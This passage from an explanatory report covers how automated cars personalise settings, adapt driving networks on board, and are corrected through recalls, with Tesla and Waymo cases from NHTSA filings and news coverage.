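The gap between how people drive and how they think they drive is harder to dismiss. Another simulator study, *Driving comfort, enjoyment and acceptance of automated driving* (Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems, 2018), found that younger drivers were more comfortable with a familiar driving style, but older drivers preferred an unfamiliar, faster one. A plausible reason is that older people drive slowly to allow for their slower reactions, which an automated car does not share.

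Both results suggest that a car should learn more from how its owner reacts to its driving than from how the owner drives. For example, a driver who repeatedly lengthens the following distance the car has chosen gives direct evidence of the distance she wants it to keep.

### Remembering places

With trained parking, the driver deliberately teaches the car. The driver parks once while the car records its path and the fixed objects around it, such as walls, posts and kerbs. On a later visit, the car recognises those objects, locates itself relative to the stored path and steers along it, while its sensors watch for obstacles. Volkswagen's memory function for parking covers about the last 50 metres of a journey, enough for a long driveway. Chinese carmakers, including Li Auto and XPeng, have developed similar functions that learn a regular commuting route before assisting the driver on it.

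Here the car stores a path or a route, and the driver knows that it exists and roughly what it contains, so it is easier to understand than a learned driving style. But a demonstration does not include the driver's reasons. If she swings wide to avoid a neighbour's skip, the car may go on swinging wide after the skip has gone. If she teaches the car her commute on a Sunday, when cars may use the bus lane, the same route could be unlawful on Monday morning. The car therefore needs to read the signs each time and give them priority over the stored route.

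The surroundings can change too. Snow can cover the kerb, or someone can remove the hedge that the car used to find its position. A well-designed system then does not begin the manoeuvre and prompts the driver to park manually. A partial match is more dangerous because the car may then follow the learned path from slightly the wrong position.

### How learned settings go wrong

Habits, unlike a car's physical properties, vary with the driver, and many cars have more than one driver. Suppose Anna likes a gap of 2.0 seconds and the car has learned this. Ben then makes five trips at 1.2 seconds, and after each one the car closes a fifth of the remaining difference. It now follows at 1.46 seconds, so when Anna next drives at 100 km/h, she is about 15 metres closer to the car in front than she likes. Separate profiles solve the problem if the car can reliably identify the driver, which it may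 not be able to do if Anna and Ben share a key.

The wet-road problem in openpilot has an equivalent in driving style. A driver with a sleeping baby in the back brakes and accelerates very gently for a month, and one with a broken foot may react slowly for longer. The car has no obvious way to tell that these changes are temporary. Comma.ai could discard the tyre estimate after each drive because the software relearns it quickly, but personalisation would be of little use if the car also discarded what it had learned about the driver after each drive. Forgetting old data gradually is a compromise, but the car's estimate of the driver's style is then wrong for a while both during the unusual period and after it.

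A car's learned settings can drift slowly without any unusual event. Suppose a car is programmed to treat the absence of a complaint as approval, and shortens its following gap by 2 per cent after each trip on which the driver does not brake. Starting from 1.6 seconds, the gap falls below 1.0 second after 24 trips. Each change is at most 0.032 seconds, or about 90 centimetres at 100 km/h, so the driver may never notice one. Limiting the size of each step does not prevent this drift. Openpilot measures its permitted range for the steering response from a fixed preset value, so the estimate cannot pass the limit however many drives it takes. If a developer measured the range from the last learned value instead, the limit would move with each update and the estimate could keep drifting.

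A reset is the simplest remedy for all of these failures, if the driver can find it and knows when to use it. A used car may still have the previous owner's following distance, and replacing part of the steering immediately makes the learned response wrong. The Genesis menu helps because it displays the current settings. It would help more if the car also displayed the factory settings and the date of the last change, since a driver who sees only today's following distance cannot tell that it was longer a month ago.

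## Driving networks that keep training on the road

A developer can test the extremes of a learned steering response before sale, because the response is a single number with a fixed range. A driving network has millions of parameters, and researchers have built systems that keep changing some of them while the car drives. They call this test-time training or test-time adaptation, because in machine learning "test time" means any use of a network after its original training. These changes can affect what the car detects, where it decides to go and how accurately it steers.

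### A training signal without labels

Ordinary training needs the right answer for every example, but on the road nobody labels where the pedestrians are in the camera images or what a good driver would do. The software therefore computes a substitute error from information it has, such as its own output or what the sensors measure a moment later. It then takes a gradient step to reduce that error, as in training before release, and uses the changed parameters for its next decision.

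A common substitute is entropy, which measures how undecided a network's output is. *Tent* (2020) made it the whole training objective. If a network with parameters $\theta$ gives each possible answer $c$ the probability $p_\theta(c)$, the error to reduce is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_c p_\theta(c)\,\log p_\theta(c)$$

This is zero when the network gives one answer a probability of 1, and highest when it gives all answers the same probability. It needs no labels because it depends only on the network's predictions.

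In fog, a network might give a 60 per cent probability that a shape at the roadside is a pedestrian, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.67. Five gradient steps of size 1, applied directly to the network's raw score, raise the probability to 75 per cent and lower the entropy to 0.56. If the probability had started at 40 per cent, the same steps would have lowered it to 25 per cent. The method strengthens whichever answer already has the higher probability, without any evidence about which answer is right.

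Tent can still help in fog, because fog affects the whole image. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), Tent changes only the parameters that rescale and shift signals between the network's layers. If fog has weakened many of those signals in a similar way, one rescaling may restore many detections at once, including low-confidence ones.

Small errors can accumulate over many steps, so some methods keep two copies of the network. The working copy drives and takes the gradient steps. The other copy, the teacher, is a running average of the working copy's parameters:

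$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_t = \alpha\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, the teacher moves only 1 per cent of the way towards the working copy at each step, so one bad image barely changes it. The working copy then trains on the teacher's predictions in place of the missing labels. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes methods of this kind that also move randomly chosen parameters back towards their original values, so that the network keeps more of what it learned before release.

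### A private road, then recorded traffic

On-board training of a real car predates these methods. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues taught a Renault Twizy, a small electric car, to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. They used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward. The network started with random parameters, received images from one camera, and chose a steering angle and a speed. Its reward was forward speed, and an attempt ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h.

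While the safety driver put the car back in the middle of the lane, the on-board computer ran 250 training steps in about 25 seconds. A version that trained on a compressed form of the images drove the route without an intervention after 11 attempts, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres. A version that used the raw images still needed one intervention after 35 attempts, while a car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 interventions.

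The safety driver had a great deal of control over this learning. Taking over stopped the car and supplied the training signal. If the driver took over for a reason other than bad driving, such as an approaching vehicle, an "undo" command restored the network to its state before that attempt. Owners also take over when the car is driving well, for example to turn off for petrol, so they would need a similar command and the training to use it. Kendall and colleagues point out that interventions become rarer as the car improves, which weakens the training signal.

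Later researchers have mostly started with a trained network and tested small changes to it on recorded traffic. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) adapts a planner that scores 8,192 possible paths and picks the best. The method sorts 100 of these paths into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each direction. It then converts the five totals to shares and computes their entropy. Without the sorting, the method would push the planner away from directions that contain many nearly identical paths, such as straight ahead. Before each decision, the software takes one gradient step on this entropy, averaged over four earlier frames, and changes only the part of the network that scores the paths.

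They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded scenes. The planner receives 1.5 seconds of sensor data and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simulation then moves the car along that path, but the other road users do not react to it. The score, out of 100, combines collisions, staying on the road, safety margin, comfort and progress. Adaptation raised the score from 90.3 to 92.6, and the human drivers' paths scored 94.8.

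On 229 difficult scenes, the score rose more, from 56.5 to 74.1. It rose from 32.6 to 76.5 in the seven roundabout scenes but fell from 71.6 to 59.3 in the 11 scenes where the car had to yield, for example to pedestrians. With so few scenes, neither change is reliable. The drop still matters for human control, because a car can improve on average while responding less well to one of the most important human reasons.

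Fang and colleagues adapted both perception and planning. Their method uses the car's movement as well as entropy. It gives the network the previous frame again and compares the current position the network predicts for the car with the car's actual position. The software keeps a parameter change only if it reduces this difference, and otherwise restores the old values.

They added artificial noise, fog, snow and other disturbances to recorded scenes. With severe noise, the average distance between the path planned by UniAD, an end-to-end driving network, and the path actually driven rose from 0.94 to 1.38 metres. Adaptation reduced it to 1.25. The collision rate went from 0.29 per cent to 0.95 with noise, and back to 0.72 with adaptation. The method therefore repaired about a third of the damage, and the car remained much worse than it was with clear images. It changed about 30,000 of UniAD's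 132 million parameters and took 47 milliseconds per frame. (The paper gives an average of 0.11 per cent of parameters across six networks, but its own counts work out at about 0.01 per cent.)

The movement signal may be much weaker in a car that drives itself. In the recordings, the tested network was not in control, so the car's position showed how someone else had driven. When a car follows its own plan, its position mostly shows that it carried out the plan. If the network steers towards the kerb and the car goes there, the prediction was accurate and the software has nothing to correct. A simulation in which the network controls the car is therefore a better test. Fang and colleagues describe one such drive with corrupted images. Without adaptation, UniAD had a sideswipe collision with a car cutting in. With adaptation, it completed the route without a collision. This result is encouraging,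 but one drive cannot show how often adaptation helps.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems*, propose a more ambitious design, in which training in use could reach every layer of a large network. The network predicts what the sensors will measure, and the difference between prediction and measurement becomes the error. In the local version, each layer $i$ gets its own error $e^{[i]}$ and changes its parameters by

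$$\Delta\theta^{[i]} = \eta_i\, J^{[i]} e^{[i]}$$

where $\eta_i$ is the step size and $J^{[i]}$ measures how strongly the layer's output depends on its parameters. Each correction then depends on an error close to the parameters it changes, instead of one that has passed back through the whole network. A network that receives an image and has to reproduce the same image could simply learn to copy it. The design prevents this by making the network predict one sensor's data from another's, or the present from the past.

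Shen and colleagues report no experiments and leave the full proof of stability to a companion paper. Their short argument that the error will shrink assumes that outside changes are negligible compared with the speed of learning. That assumption is doubtful when a child runs into the road. A network could also predict its sensor readings correctly and still drive badly, for example by predicting the view from a car that is about to hit a wall.

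### How on-board training goes wrong

A network that trains on new data can lose old skills, because it uses the same parameters for old and new skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Shaheen, Hanif and colleagues write in *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems* (2021) that standard networks forget most of what they learned about earlier tasks when they train on a new one. A car that trained through a long snowy winter might be worse at judging dry roads in spring.

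One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for the old skills. Its standard form is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how important parameter $i$ was for the old skills, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Suppose a parameter has the value 1, and the error on the new data is $(\theta - 2)^2$, which alone would move it to 2. The parameter settles at 1.2 if it is important ($\lambda F_i/2 = 4$) and at 1.8 if it is unimportant ($\lambda F_i/2 = 0.25$). After several tasks, so many parameters are important that the network can hardly learn anything new. Another remedy, rehearsal, mixes stored examples of old situations into the new training, which takes up memory in the car.

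Resetting the network often reduces forgetting, but the network can still reinforce its own mistakes. In the *Centaur* experiment, the original planner failed completely, scoring zero, in 15.6 per cent of the scenes. Entropy was high in 62.8 per cent of those failures. In the rest, more than a third, the planner was wrong but fairly confident, and a method that rewards certainty has little chance of correcting such errors. Sima and colleagues show one scene where adaptation left a confident bad choice unchanged.

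Developers can filter what the network trains on. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), another survey, reports that training on high-entropy examples, where the network's predictions are uncertain, can hurt performance, so some methods skip them. This makes adaptation safer, but the network then learns least from these uncertain cases, which on-board learning is supposed to help with.

Fang and colleagues reject changes that make the position error worse, and this check seems to matter a lot. When they removed it, the adapted network had slightly more collisions than the network that did not adapt. They also keep every changed parameter within 0.005 of the teacher's value, but with their setting of $\alpha = 0.8$, the teacher's value can itself move by up to 0.001 at each step. If 1,000 steps all went in the same direction and passed the check, a parameter could change by 1 in total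 without any single step breaking the limit. Openpilot prevents this kind of drift by keeping the steering response within a fixed range. In their experiment, Fang and colleagues prevented long-term drift by resetting the network after each recorded scene.

Input can also be unrepresentative or malicious. A car that makes the same commute every day collects thousands of similar images, and a dirty lens can make all of them misleading. An attacker could put altered signs along a route that a car often uses. A frozen network is affected only until the car has passed the signs, but a network that trains on them may keep the error and apply it elsewhere. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that safety and security are closely linked in AI systems because these systems process everything in their surroundings. Random noise and simulated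 fog are a weak test of this danger, since an attacker would choose images for their effect on training.

### Keeping the weights and adding a memory

A car can also use experience without changing its network's parameters (weights). The software stores descriptions of past situations, perhaps with a good path for each. When the car meets a similar situation, the software retrieves the stored case and gives it to the planner as extra input. *DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions MTRDrive, a system that stores typical examples of unusual scenes for this purpose. *Expand-and-Prune* (2026) also keeps the planner's weights fixed, but changes the set of possible paths the planner considers.

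A memory of stored cases is easier to control than a retrained network, because a developer can list its entries, delete a bad one and test the same network with and without it. None of this is practical when what a network has learned is spread over thousands of parameters. But the software can retrieve the wrong case. If it matches a junction with a traffic light to one without, the stored path may be dangerous even though both scenes look alike.

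Xing and colleagues combine a memory of failures with temporary training. Before deployment, they run the driving network on recorded or synthetic scenes and store the ones where it scores badly, each with an expert's path. In use, the software looks for stored failures with a similar road layout or traffic. If it finds a close enough match, it trains small add-ons to the network on those cases, then uses the adapted network to choose a path. The add-ons start fresh for each scene, and the main network does not change.

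On NAVSIM, this raised the score from 91.0 to 92.3, and enlarging the memory to 10,000 cases raised it to 94.1. The gain depended on good matches. When the software searched by a general description of the scene instead of by road layout and traffic, the score fell to 90.7, which is worse than using no memory. A loose similarity threshold gave 90.4, and a very strict one gave 89.4. The result for the strict threshold is odd, because a system that rarely adapts should score about the same as one that never does.

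These experiments also include a rare direct comparison with retraining before release. When Xing and colleagues trained add-ons on the stored failures in advance and froze them, the score reached only 91.2. Choosing the relevant failures for each scene seems to have helped more than training on all of them at once. However, they retrained only the part of the network that plans the path, and a developer could retrain the whole network on far more data.

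### Whether cars should learn this way

The experiments differ in where they took place and in how long the network kept what it had learned.

| Work | What changes in use | Where the researchers tested it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | The driving network | On a private road, with a safety driver | For the whole experiment, unless the driver undoes it |
| Sima and colleagues | The part that scores paths | On recorded scenes, with simulated execution of the plan | One update before each decision |
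| Fang and colleagues | Parameters that rescale and shift signals | On recorded scenes and in simulation | At most one scene on recorded data |
| Xing and colleagues | Small add-ons to the planner | On recorded scenes, with simulated execution of the plan | One scene |
| Shen and colleagues | Potentially every layer | No experiments | No fixed end |

None of this research documents a production vehicle that retrains its driving network on board. Shen and colleagues write that developers normally deploy such models with fixed parameters, and *OEL-AD* describes most current methods as frozen. Both papers propose an alternative, and their general remarks are not based on a check of individual carmakers' products. The remarks suggest that on-board retraining is at least unusual in cars on sale, but do not rule it out.

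Advocates of training on the road argue that developers can never collect every rare situation in advance, which is hard to deny. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) say that anything physically possible can happen on a road, so a vehicle will always meet situations that nobody has tested. But they conclude that vehicles should send data to developers, who then improve and retest the software. Shen and colleagues think that more data alone cannot solve the problem, and cite repeated collisions between automated cars and stationary emergency vehicles.

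On-board training probably would not have prevented those collisions. A car approaching a parked fire engine has a few seconds and no label that identifies its mistake. Anything it learns from a crash comes too late to prevent that crash, and helps other cars only if someone shares it. On-board training makes more sense for conditions that last, such as an hour of fog, because the network has time to adjust and then benefit from the adjustment. The experiments with fog and noise support this, although only on recordings and in simulation.

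Ullrich and colleagues object that adaptive online learning would make safety depend on how each vehicle is used. A car driven for two years on empty country roads could end up worse at noticing cyclists than one driven in a busy city, and a family could then buy it second-hand. They argue that behaviour should be consistent across the fleet, and favour regular retraining away from the vehicle, comparable to periodic technical inspections.

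This is a strong objection to learning that lasts for months. It applies much less to a car that resets its network after every scene, because two such cars with the same release and the same sensor data would behave alike whatever their histories. A developer could also test such a car by replaying recorded scenes from the same starting point. However, the car doesn't keep what it learns after each scene, so any permanent improvement still has to come from the developer.

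## How developers change vehicles after sale, with recorded cases

Developers make lasting improvements through design updates. In the United States, a company that corrects a safety defect this way must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Tesla's and Waymo's filings give dates and reasons for their decisions. Several of the changes did not stop, or may not have stopped, the behaviour the company wanted to remove.

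### From a recording to a release

If a developer learns that its cars brake hard on the motorway for drifting plastic bags, people make decisions at every step of the correction, but a growing part of the work is automated.

| Step | What people decide | What runs automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Which events the cars should record | Each car saves and uploads matching clips |
| Retraining | Which clips or scores to use, and how much each counts | The training program sets the parameters |
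| Shadow testing | Which disagreements with the current version matter | The new version computes commands that the car ignores |
| Simulation and road tests | Which situations to test, and what counts as a pass | The simulator runs and scores the drives |
| Staged release | When to move on to more cars | The cars download the new version |
| Withdrawal | Whether to restore the old version or stop the service | The cars reinstall the old version |

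The engineers need recordings of bags, but the fleet films too much to keep it all. They send the cars a trigger, a small program that saves a short clip when a certain condition is met. Here the condition might be that the car braked hard and the driver pressed the accelerator within a second. If 500,000 cars each drive 30 km a day and a bag causes trouble once every 100,000 km, the fleet encounters about 150 of these bags a day. A single test car at the same daily distance would take about nine years to encounter one.

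Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in 2021 that the company had used 221 triggers to save clips for one set of training data. Triggers also save many irrelevant clips, which people or software must then sort. In December 2025, Waymo described how a separate model, the Critic, searches recorded drives for behaviour worth correcting. A person still decides what counts as bad driving for the Critic, but may never see most of the clips it selects.

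In software made of written rules, an engineer could now add an instruction to drive through light objects that move with the wind. Her colleagues could read it and object to it. With a learned driving policy, she changes the mix of examples. If $q$ is the share of bag clips in the training data, training reduces

$$L(\theta) = (1-q)\,L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + q\,L_{\text{bags}}(\theta)$$

Suppose a change to the parameters would cut the average error on bags from 0.50 to 0.10 but raise the error on ordinary driving from 0.020 to 0.022. If bags appear in one clip in 10,000, the change raises $L$, and training will not settle on it. If the engineer raises their share to one in 100, the same change lowers $L$ by 0.002. By choosing $q$, she has accepted slightly worse driving elsewhere in exchange for fewer needless stops. But she cannot tell from $q$ where the driving gets worse, and it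 might be in how the car brakes for a child in a white raincoat.

When the policy trains by trial and error in simulation, the engineer chooses a scoring rule instead. She might give one point for every 100 metres of progress and take away five for every hard stop. A hard stop then cancels the points for 500 metres of progress, whether it was needless or saved someone's life. She can add a large penalty for collisions, but she has to think of it, and then test how the policy behaves under the new rule.

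Before the new version controls a car, the developer may run it in shadow mode, as comma.ai did with its steering-delay program. The new version computes what it would do while the old version or the driver controls the car. When the old version brakes for a bag and the new one would have driven on, for example, the car saves the clip for the engineers. This tests the new version on real roads without adding risk. But each image comes from where the old version or the driver took the car, so shadow testing cannot show whether the new version would have recovered after moving half a metre to the left.

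A simulator can show this, because the simulated car goes where the new version steers it. Some simulators now generate the camera images with neural networks. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described one that lets engineers replay old failures with a new driving network. The same year, Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, presented GAIA-2, a model that generates video from several cameras at once and lets engineers choose the weather, the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. They could use it to put the plastic bag on a wet road at night with a lorry close behind. A generated bag may not move like a real one, though, so developers also test on tracks and public roads.

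Finally, the developer installs the new version on a small part of the fleet and adds more cars if nothing goes wrong. A staged release is good at catching common faults but much worse at catching rare ones. If a fault appears once in a million kilometres, 1,000 cars each driving 30 km a day would take about a month to encounter it. Once the version is installed on all 500,000 cars in a fleet, the fault would appear 15 times a day.

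### Tesla's radar whitelist

In September 2016 Tesla announced a plan to let the fleet's experience change how its cars braked, without an engineer approving each change. A few months earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had driven into the side of a lorry's trailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla wanted its cars to brake for objects that only the radar had detected. But metal signs and bridges reflect radar strongly. Where the road dips or rises, a sign above it can look like an obstacle ahead, and braking hard for it could cause a crash.

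Tesla planned to use its cars to identify harmless objects. At first they would only record the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects. Each car would calculate when it would have braked, compare this with what the driver did and upload the result. If several cars passed an object safely, with Autopilot on or off, Tesla would add the object's location to a whitelist in its database. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake mildly for radar objects that the camera had missed. They would brake harder as the system's confidence that a collision was coming rose.

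Tesla's whitelist begins as shadow testing, but the results directly change how the cars behave. Tesla's engineers chose the method and the number of safe passes required, so the whitelist is a design update. But the cars could stop braking for a particular bridge without anyone reviewing it, so each entry is more like in-service adaptation, except that it applies to the whole fleet. Drivers supplied the evidence through ordinary driving and did not approve the entries either.

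The weakness of the whitelist is that it records where cars passed safely but not why. Cars can drive under a sign because the road beneath it is clear. If a lorry breaks down there, its radar reflection comes from almost the same place as the sign's, and a car that relies on the list may dismiss both. A developer could reduce this danger by storing the reflection's height and strength as well as its location, if the radar measures them precisely enough. A bad entry is easy to delete once someone notices it, but that may not happen until after a crash.

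### Tesla's settings and a withdrawn release

Other Tesla changes were ordinary decisions by the company. In December 2020 Tesla began to let people play games on the central touchscreen while the car was moving, not just when it was parked. The games were for passengers, but the driver could see and reach the screen. NHTSA opened an investigation of about 580,000 cars in December 2021, and within days Tesla agreed to lock the games while a car was moving.

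Tesla also included a setting for rolling stops in an early version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more ambitious driver-assistance product. At some junctions where every driver has to stop, the car could continue at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if it detected no other road users nearby. Tesla presumably wanted the car to drive more like human drivers, many of whom roll through stops. But rolling stops are illegal, and after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in early 2022 and disabled the setting.

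Both changes were easy to reverse because each was a separate function with a condition that an engineer could read. The rolling stop would have been harder to remove if a network had learned it from human drivers. With no setting to disable, Tesla would have had to retrain the network with enough full stops to outweigh the rolling ones, and test whether the car now also stopped where it shouldn't.

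Soon after Tesla released FSD Beta 10.3 to customers in October 2021, some cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. Tesla traced the fault to a break in communication between two computer chips, which could make the neural networks misjudge the speed of other vehicles. The company switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking in affected cars, restored the previous version and sent out a corrected one within about two days. Tesla's recall covered 11,704 vehicles.

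Withdrawal worked about as well as it can in this case, because the fault was common enough to appear at once, only customers in the test programme had the release, and the old version was still available. Even so, some cars briefly had no automatic emergency braking, a safety function unrelated to their owners' reasons for wanting the update.

Digital Trends reports that Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls were not sufficient to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. It sent the cars an over-the-air update intended to change how drivers behaved. The update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the steering function on and off, and added further checks. It could also suspend the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

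The remedy's success depended on the drivers, who may become less vigilant as a system gets better at routine driving. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes after the update and its own tests of updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A car can therefore have the update installed and still have the problem the recall was meant to fix. Digital Trends notes that a high completion rate shows only that the company delivered the fix.

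A later investigation raises a similar doubt about FSD, which is supposed to detect when glare, dust or something else in the air has reduced what its cameras can see, and to warn the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA moved its inquiry into this function to a more advanced stage, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Digital Trends, the agency was concerned that both the original version and the updated one might miss poor visibility or fail to give an adequate warning. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the update failed. Recognising every kind of glare is harder than locking a game while the car moves, because it requires something much closer to good judgement than a reliable speed reading.

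### Waymo's school-bus fix

In 2025, a design update introduced a fault in how Waymo's cars responded to school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars would sometimes slow or stop for such a bus and then drive on too early. The fault first appeared with the driverless software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September.

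The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as blocking the school bus, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

Keeping clear of buses is sensible, and the new predictions may well have been better on average. Together, though, they made the car act on the wrong reason, because other vehicles need to stay still when a school bus has its stop arm out. Engineers who tested only the accuracy of the new predictions could easily have missed this mistake, because it appeared in how the car used the predictions.

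According to the filing, Waymo's monitoring identified an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then went past a bus. In October its engineers found the cause while analysing an increase in such events. On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule. After validating the hotfix, Waymo rolled it out gradually from 5 to 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to conduct a recall, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses, and Waymo filed the report on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the hotfix.

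This helps with tracing, because the record gives the cause, the date of the hotfix decision and the committee that approved it. However, Waymo does not say who approved the August release that the hotfix corrected.

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, despite a request from authorities in Texas. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had also asked the company whether it would stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. Her letter mentioned 19 documented incidents in Austin. The city's school district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test in a car park, but an official said that two or three more violations followed.

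One incident after the fix differed from the failure described in the recall. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus. It then prompted a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

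Here the car stopped correctly, and the human assistant, who had some authority over it, made the mistake. Retraining the network to recognise buses better might have made the question unnecessary, but would not have corrected the assistant's wrong answer. Waymo could have required a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, or made the car wait for as long as it detected a stop arm, whatever the assistant answered. Adding a human decision does not always add meaningful human control, because the assistant may have a poor view or too little time.

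In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and had received no citations since March 2026.

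The agency's statement that most incidents came after the fix could be true even if the fix made them much less frequent. Waymo finished installing the fix only eight weeks after the first event it knew of. If the cars illegally passed three buses a week during that time, there would be 24 incidents. If the fix then cut the rate by two thirds, to one a week, most incidents would have come after the fix once 25 weeks had passed. NHTSA has kept the total number confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates. A fair comparison would also depend on the size of the fleet and the number of school days.

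Waymo's reply also has gaps, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation and schools were closed for part of the period since March. If the cars did improve, later changes probably contributed, since the cars kept passing buses after the November 2025 release.

Both sides could also be right. Waymo's recall covered one mechanism, in which a car set off again to avoid blocking another vehicle. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to this mechanism all came before 17 November 2025. Its engineers may have removed the mechanism completely while cars kept passing buses for other reasons, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant. But the law requires the car to stay behind the bus whatever the cause, so fixing one mechanism completely is not enough to comply.

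### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo followed a similar pattern over several months of 2026 as it tried to keep its cars out of roadworks on freeways (motorways). The table combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with dates from an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

| Date | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
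|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned roadworks | Restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed new software in June |
| 5 and 6 November | Three cars entered a closure on Route 101, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | Suspended freeway service and filed another recall, with the remedy still in development |

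Waymo said that in the May events its software may have put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Engineers can correct the first problem by changing the priorities, so that a car does not cross a line of cones to avoid something less dangerous. Correcting the second requires the car to recognise arrangements of cones, signs and vehicles that may be new to it. Engineers cannot list every arrangement in advance, because crews set up roadworks differently and move them overnight.

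Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in the first version of this filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June. In the amended version of 2 July, Waymo reported that the new software was better at recognising roadworks and gave them more priority over other hazards. The software also slowed the car when it might already be in roadworks, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo added better information about planned closures and more opportunity for remote assistance. It started to install the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June.

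Slowing down is a sensible part of this because it limits the harm when another part fails. The car must still detect that something is wrong, and a passenger can do little if it does not. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade describes riding in a Waymo with his fiancée in May when it drove through roadworks. He saw signs, lights and police in the distance, and felt the car speed up.

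California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permits in the state, banned the company's driverless cars from all freeways on 11 November. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active roadworks. It stressed that the latest incidents followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work, which includes showing that the cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles.

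According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that those on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. The absence of collisions matters, but "isolated" is hard to accept when seven cars made much the same mistake on one day in May and three did in November. Human drivers mostly misread a line of cones one at a time, whereas cars running the same software release are likely to misread it in the same way until the company or the road crew stops them.

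This is compatible with a good overall safety record. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling. Roadworks, where people work on foot beside fast traffic, make up a small share of those miles, so the average can improve for years while the cars remain bad at handling them.

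On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. The other followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

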